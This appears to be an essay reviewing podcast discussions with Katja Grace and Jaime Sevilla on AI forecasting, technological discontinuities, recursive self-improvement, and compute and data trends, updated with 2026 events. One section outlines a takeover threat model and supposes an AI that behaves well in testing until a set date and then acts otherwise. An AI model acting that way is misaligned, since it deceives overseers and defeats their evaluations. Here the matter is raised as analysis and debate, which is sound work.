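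Experts have also underestimated near-term progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test.

Other forecasters have done better, which doesn't necessarily make their long-range dates more reliable. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 exercise were about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030. But Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 had predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. This is a problem for Grace's preferred approach, because people can agree on what they know directly and still draw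 very different conclusions about HLMI.

### How long AI takes to pass people

Surveys say little about whether AI will pass human ability suddenly. Grace had often heard that in narrow tasks AI progresses slowly to a mediocre human level and is superhuman soon afterwards. AI Impacts checked this by measuring how long AI took to get from beginners' performance to that of the best people:

| Task | Years to cross the human range |
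|---|---|
| Recognising images in the ImageNet collection | about 3 |
| StarCraft | 21 |
| Go | 30 |
| Chess | 30 |
| Draughts | 38 |

Filan found the long periods hard to believe. Human minds are much more like each other than like any other animal's, and he doubted that some species of fish is better at maths than his friend but worse than he is. He would have expected a machine that reached the bottom of such a narrow range to reach the top soon afterwards. Grace replied that wheelbarrows all have the same basic design, but some have flat tyres or bent frames, and a badly damaged one barely works. If people likewise share a design and differ in how many things have gone wrong with it, their performance could range from excellent almost down to zero.

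Filan then suggested that effort might explain the range, since most people never try hard at chess. Grace answered that plenty of enthusiasts try hard and get nowhere near the top. Filan's knowledge of Go supported her point, since AI took about 15 years to get from the level of a good amateur to that of the best professionals.

ImageNet may have been quick because evolution made nearly everyone good at recognising things, while nobody is naturally good at chess. Grace also warned that the figure was vague because AI Impacts had few measurements of human performance. It had tested some of its own staff, but their scores depended on how bored they got looking at pictures of dogs.

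The data refute the claim that narrow AI usually passes quickly through the human range. They are weaker evidence about how many years the next crossing will take, because most of the cases are board games and the speed of a crossing depends on how fast the technology is improving at the time. Grace's most extreme example was timekeeping, where machines took about 3,000 years to go from the level of the worst human to better than the best, finishing with the pendulum clocks of the 1660s. When Filan called that shockingly long, she said everything was happening more slowly then. By the same reasoning, 30 years of chess research might correspond to far fewer years at today's rate of investment.

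### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts measured the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. In 38 trends, its researchers found ten discontinuities that were clearly worth more than a century of progress each. This doesn't mean a quarter of technologies jump, because the researchers had asked people to suggest likely cases, some technologies accounted for several trends, and one trend could contain more than one jump.

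An invention's fame was a poor guide to the size of the discontinuity it caused. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only a moderate discontinuity, and American cotton production was already rising steeply before it. Penicillin didn't produce a clear jump in the measures of syphilis treatment that Grace and her colleagues could find. The drug before it was so much better than mercury, or deliberately infecting patients with malaria, that people had called that drug the magic bullet.

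Filan concluded that jumps in technological progress are common enough for a decent argument to make one believable, but too rare to expect in any given technology. Grace broadly agreed, and added that a jump at one particular level of progress, such as the human level, is much less likely than a jump at some point.

Filan suggested that human evolution might provide a decent argument. Apes became humans quickly on an evolutionary timescale, so there might be a simple algorithm for intelligence that somebody could find one day. Grace offered another explanation, that people do well because they communicate and build on each other's knowledge. An AI that was good at communicating could share in that knowledge, but would not easily get ahead of everyone else. She also thought human intelligence might be an old ability put to a new use. If programmers spent decades on chess and then tried a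 similar game, "shmess", their progress in shmess would look like a jump from nothing, even though they had done most of the work on chess.

### AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. Filan asked why this wouldn't run out of control. Grace said such feedback already existed throughout the economy, so people were already in a slow intelligence explosion. She said anyone who expected AI to push it into a new regime needed a further argument, preferably a quantitative model, and she hadn't seen one.

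Filan replied that AI's feedback loop is unusually tight. Better bread makes people healthier, and eventually a few more of them invent better ways to make bread, whereas better machine learning directly adds to the intelligence that the research needs. He added that the argument was less compelling once he had said it aloud. Grace accepted that tighter loops probably go faster, other things being equal, but said that programmers already use software to write better software, and the result so far hadn't been terrifying. She didn't claim that the loop would stay slow. She argued that a sudden explosion would require AI's usefulness in AI research to jump from poor to very good, which she thought unlikely given the history of technology.

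Respondents to her surveys were divided on whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, and in all three rounds the median answer was about even odds. But the median chance they gave of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI was only 20%.

By 2026 AI was contributing much more to its own development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) covered a report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious, calling recursive self-improvement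 a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true if AI's help is part of what keeps progress on its old trend as improvements get harder to find. They are harder to reconcile for the recent gains, which the October report attributed mainly to other causes. Either way, one of the leading laboratories had a tight loop and a steady rate of progress, as Grace's argument would allow. This doesn't test what happens when people no longer have to steer most of the work, and forecasters disagree about that stage. METR ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 because some thought that automating AI research would transform the economy, while others were sceptical. The answer depends partly on whether computing power would limit the research,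 which Filan later discussed with Sevilla.

### The steps Grace doubted

Grace's doubts about sudden progress were part of a wider examination of the argument that AI might kill everyone. In her account, the argument was that superhuman AI is possible, perhaps soon, that it would have goals, that those goals would be bad for people, and that it would achieve them. She was unsure how far AI could surpass humans in the tasks that matter, especially against people with good software of their own. Filan answered that people are still getting better at mathematics and at conquering countries. Grace thought AI might turn out to be only partly goal-directed, but Filan expected training to favour systems that pursue goals, because searching for the best option is a simple and effective way to succeed. She was also unsure whether AI's goals would be further from a given person's than other people's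 goals are. Filan worried that very different goals can look the same in testing, such as behaving well until a certain date and then going wild. Finally, Grace doubted that the most competent agent takes everything, since clever people also need trust and luck, and others try to stop those who cheat. Filan thought people and dogs were a better comparison, because dogs are easy to trick. Despite her doubts about particular steps, Grace still thought the danger deserved attention. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (2026), she recommended a podcast version of her own case for the danger.

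## Jaime Sevilla on compute, data and algorithms, October 2024

Filan accepted most of the measurements that Sevilla and his colleagues at Epoch AI had made. His hardest questions were about what those measurements imply for AGI.

### The trends in 2024

Sevilla told Filan that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. If the two effects multiply, the largest training runs were gaining the equivalent of a twelvefold increase in compute each year.

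Better chips account for growth of 35% a year, which leaves a factor of three to explain. Developers trained for longer and switched to less precise, faster arithmetic, but mostly they spent more money.

Sevilla said the straightness of the trend in training compute kept him awake at night. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had written a story in which the best model of 2024 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Filan found the same number on Epoch's website in 2024. Sevilla guessed that developers scale up gradually because a giant run that fails is very expensive, and because they learn from each run how to do the next. They also gain by waiting, since the same money buys a better model a year later. These are good reasons to scale up gradually, but they don't explain why compute grows fourfold a year rather than twofold.

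### Estimating a secret number

Many developers no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it. Epoch's researchers guessed how many chips Google had and how long it trained Gemini Ultra. They also worked out how much compute other models would have needed to match Gemini's benchmark scores. Both methods gave roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, though Sevilla told Filan that the figure could be off by a factor of five.

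The benchmark estimate assumes that Google got about as much performance from each FLOP as its rivals did. A large error from this assumption is less likely because the hardware estimate gives a similar result. At fourfold annual growth, a factor of five is about 14 months of progress, which matters little for a ten-year trend but a lot for claims about a particular year.

Filan also worried about the dates Epoch assigns to models. Epoch plots each model at its public release because outsiders rarely know when training began, so a company that delays an announcement by a month shifts its model by about 12% relative to the trend. Sevilla agreed and added that models inside the companies might be two to four times larger than the public ones. These delays would distort the estimated growth rate only if they had become longer or shorter over time.

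### Two ceilings

Filan asked when developers would run out of computers. Sevilla estimated that the chipmaker TSMC was producing about a million H100s a year, and imagined one developer using them all for 100 days, or roughly 10^7 seconds:

10^6 GPUs × 10^15 FLOP per second × 10^7 seconds = 10^28 FLOP

TSMC was using only about 5% of its most advanced production for these chips. Sevilla thought a tenfold increase was plausible, which would raise the ceiling to 10^29. He thought stockpiles and better chips might raise it to 10^30. No single developer would get all of this. Companies compete for chips and need many of them to run finished models. The immediate obstacle to making more chips was a shortage of machines that package them with memory.

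The ceiling for data comes from the size of the public web, about 400 trillion tokens. According to DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, a developer makes the best use of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Sevilla and Filan combined this with the usual rule for training compute:

4 × 10^14 tokens ÷ 20 = 2 × 10^13 parameters

6 × (2 × 10^13) × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 5 × 10^28 FLOP

Filan calculated that training runs would reach this size between 2028 and 2030 if the trend continued. The estimate depends heavily on the amount of text, because more text also calls for a larger model. Filan quoted a figure of 300 trillion tokens from a paper by Epoch's Pablo Villalobos and colleagues. With that figure, the ceiling falls by almost half. Sevilla thought the two ceilings were so close by coincidence, since the web had grown for reasons unrelated to GPUs. In 2024 he considered chips the tighter limit.

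The limit that chip supply sets on training compute has since risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026) estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. By Sevilla's method, that one site could do 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, more than his 2024 figure for a year of the world's H100 production.

### Compute since the interview

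Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, while training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, so higher spending still accounts for most of the growth.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much as Gemini Ultra. Grok 4 came out in 2025, about when the trend predicted a model of that size, but no larger run had become public a year later. Some developers may not be disclosing larger runs, but others are using less compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable,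 could still have used more.

Growth may also slow. In September 2025, Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data and trends, discussed the next fifteen years on Epoch's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*. Edelman pointed out that part of the fivefold growth came from longer training runs. Epoch estimates that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach about nine months around 2027, a length beyond which it makes more sense to start later with better methods. Without further lengthening, Edelman expected growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year.

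The supply of chips supports the same conclusion. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. A developer's computing capacity can grow faster than that only if its share of the total increases, and Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories could hold much of the total within a few years.

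The data ceiling is 100 times Grok 4's training compute. Developers would take just under three years to reach it if compute grows fivefold a year, and five years if it grows 2.5-fold. Counting from 2025, that means 2028 or 2030, which is still the range Filan gave. They could run out of text sooner if they train smaller models on more of it, which makes the finished model cheaper to run. Nesov guesses that recent Claude models used about 60 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the public web has enough text for only about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP of training.

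### The rate of algorithmic progress

Filan asked whether the threefold rate would change if Epoch had picked a different level of performance. Sevilla called this problem, scale dependence, "the bane of my existence". Few people have trained models to the same performance year after year, so Epoch's researchers collected many existing language models and fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and year. They tried 14 formulas and chose one, which implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months. The range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly reduction of 1.8-fold to more than fivefold.

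In the chosen formula, a better algorithm has the same effect as multiplying the model's size and data by a fixed amount, whatever the scale. Sevilla thought this unrealistic. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, may beat older designs only above a certain size. Filan asked whether better algorithms change the constants or the exponents in the scaling law. If they change the exponents, the same improvement saves more compute in a large training run than in a small one.

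An example Sevilla gave for the threefold rate suggests how much this could matter. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had recreated GPT-2, a 2019 model that he thought had cost about $100,000 to train, for around $700. The cost had therefore fallen by a factor of about 2.7 a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. Taking out 35% a year for hardware leaves roughly a factor of two for algorithms. One small model can't settle the question, but one would expect a lower rate if many improvements help mainly in large runs.

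Filan then asked whether compute itself drives algorithmic progress, since researchers with more computers can run more experiments. Sevilla thought that it does, to a large extent, because he had heard that some laboratories were holding back on hiring so that new researchers wouldn't use up computing time the existing ones needed. AI systems that do research could speed up progress enormously if ideas are the bottleneck, but if the bottleneck is experiments, a million AI researchers would be waiting for the same machines. Better judgement about which experiments to run would still help, and one of Sevilla's colleagues was considering a benchmark to test whether AI can predict the results of experiments.

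A year later, Sevilla and Edelman both treated compute as the main limit in their most likely scenario. They expected that if compute grew at a tenth of its current speed, algorithmic progress would slow just as much. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms. If both claims are right, a shortage of chips would slow almost all AI progress, and extending Epoch's two trends separately would hide that risk. Anthropic's small training runs aren't evidence against this, because the compute total for a finished model leaves out the experiments that made it efficient.

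### Is there enough text for AGI?

In his central argument, Filan compared the data ceiling with an Epoch estimate called the Direct Approach, which works out how much compute a model would need to write like a person. Each token an imperfect model writes gives a faint clue that the writer is a machine, and the part of the model's loss above the irreducible error measures the average strength of these clues. Halving that part means a perfect judge has to read about twice as much text to identify the machine. A scaling law then gives the compute at which a model could pass for a person over the length of a tweet or a scientific paper.

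Filan said that, by this method, AI about as smart as people would take between 10^30 and 3 × 10^35 FLOP. But the public web had only enough text for 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a twentieth of the lower figure. He asked whether this meant that scaling would not produce AGI.

Sevilla answered that the estimate was an upper bound, because writing a useful scientific paper is much easier than imitating a scientist perfectly. He also warned against taking the numbers very seriously, since they depend on scaling laws holding for another ten orders of magnitude. His own, vaguer guess was that AGI would probably take more than 10^26 FLOP, which developers had nearly reached, and less than the 10^40 or so that Cotra estimated for evolution. He spread his probability roughly evenly between 10^26 and 10^36.

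This reply removes the contradiction but still leaves most of the probability above the ceiling, as Filan pointed out using a wider range, from 10^26 to 10^40. Neither of them calculated the odds. An even spread gives each factor of ten the same probability, and 5 × 10^28 is 2.7 factors of ten above 10^26. The chance that public text is enough is therefore 2.7 ÷ 10, or 27%, on Sevilla's range and 2.7 ÷ 14, or about 19%, on Filan's.

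Those odds depend on whether the ranges assume the methods of 2024, which neither man specified. If they do, five years of threefold annual algorithmic progress would make the same text equivalent to about 240 times as much, and the chances would rise to roughly 51% and 36%. That progress would also consist of new ideas, though perhaps many small ones.

Filan concluded that if the text runs out before AGI arrives, researchers need at least one more big idea. Sevilla wasn't sure how big, because the idea might just be "use synthetic data". Images and video would roughly triple the available data, enough for a couple more years of scaling. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, which over ten years would match the public web. But some studies had found that models get worse when trained on other models' output, an effect known as model collapse. Sevilla was more hopeful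 about mathematics and programming, where a developer can have a model attempt many problems, check its solutions, and train the next model only on the correct ones. Checking adds information that the model's raw output lacks.

Developers have since done something very similar with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train this way to work through problems in steps. The timing is some evidence for Sevilla's view that developers would find ways around a shortage of text, though it doesn't prove that reasoning models caused the acceleration. It is less clear how well the method works for tasks whose results can't be checked quickly, including much of the scientific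 work that AGI in Filan's sense would have to do.

Reinforcement learning also makes the Direct Approach less useful. In November 2026 OpenAI published the trend in its models' loss and proposed loss as a measure for pacing AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own curve, but noted that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. So a forecast that starts from loss will miss any abilities that stage adds. Filan had asked whether running out of text would make compute a worse guide to ability, but reinforcement learning has made loss a worse guide before the text has run out.

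### Sevilla's dates

Sevilla gave Filan only a loose timetable. He expected compute to keep growing fourfold a year until about 2030, when the largest run might use 10^29 FLOP, and then to slow down. Sometime between 2030 and 2050, developers might cross ten more orders of magnitude of compute. Starting from 10^29, that would end at 10^39, but he also said that going past 10^36 FLOP a year might "melt the earth" with waste heat. That estimate makes more sense if he was counting from the models of 2024. He didn't give a year by which he thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

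Sevilla was more specific in September 2025, when he and Edelman discussed how soon AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people. Sevilla's most likely year was 2034 and Edelman's was 2035, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Sevilla reasoned that a run of 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would be a leap nearly as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that the remaining tasks might take another hundredfold increase, to 10^31 FLOP. He called the method "very crude". It also assumes that developers solve the data problem, since 10^31 FLOP is 200 times more than public text supports.

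Sevilla could think of more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up, and said his median might be a decade later than his most likely year, which would put the median in the mid-2040s.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In the same conversation, Sevilla and Edelman discussed what AI would be able to do by 2030. Sevilla thought it most likely that AI would by then have done the bulk of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, after people had pointed it in the right direction. He mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, but added that it might not be that one. Edelman would "not be that surprised" if AI solved it within five years. (The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but whoever said this also said they weren't a mathematician, and Sevilla has a background in mathematics.)

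It took less than 15 months. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

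Sevilla was roughly right about how people and AI would divide the work, but both forecasts put the date too late. Both were also for a model trained with 10^29 FLOP, about 200 times the compute of the largest training run known in 2026. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check the answers, so early success there is weaker evidence that AI will do the other cognitive tasks sooner than forecast.

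### Does Epoch speed up AI?

Near the end, Filan asked whether Epoch's research might help companies build AI faster, and whether people worried about existential risk should mind. Sevilla said it probably did help them to some extent, but the companies already knew much of what Epoch published, and publishing it would help everyone else prepare. He was also unsure how fast AI should advance. Some days he thought society needed more time, and other days he thought AI should advance faster, partly so that it could help solve the safety problem.

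Filan wondered whether the companies really knew it already. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that people who work hard at forecasting can do about as well as intelligence analysts with access to secrets, so Epoch might understand the trends better than the companies. Sevilla partly agreed and said that the companies see the trees while Epoch sees the forest. That is a good argument for Epoch's work, but it weakens his defence, because research that tells companies something new is more likely to help them.

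Sevilla's main example of a benefit was regulation. The US executive order on AI then in force placed extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. He didn't know how officials had chosen this threshold; he suspected they had used Epoch's data to find a level no model had yet reached but companies might reach within a year.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because models need less compute to reach the same abilities. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would need only about 10^25 two years later. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not have exceeded the limit in the order. backslashN called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, and guessed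 that a developer using the newest methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Claude Fable 5.0.
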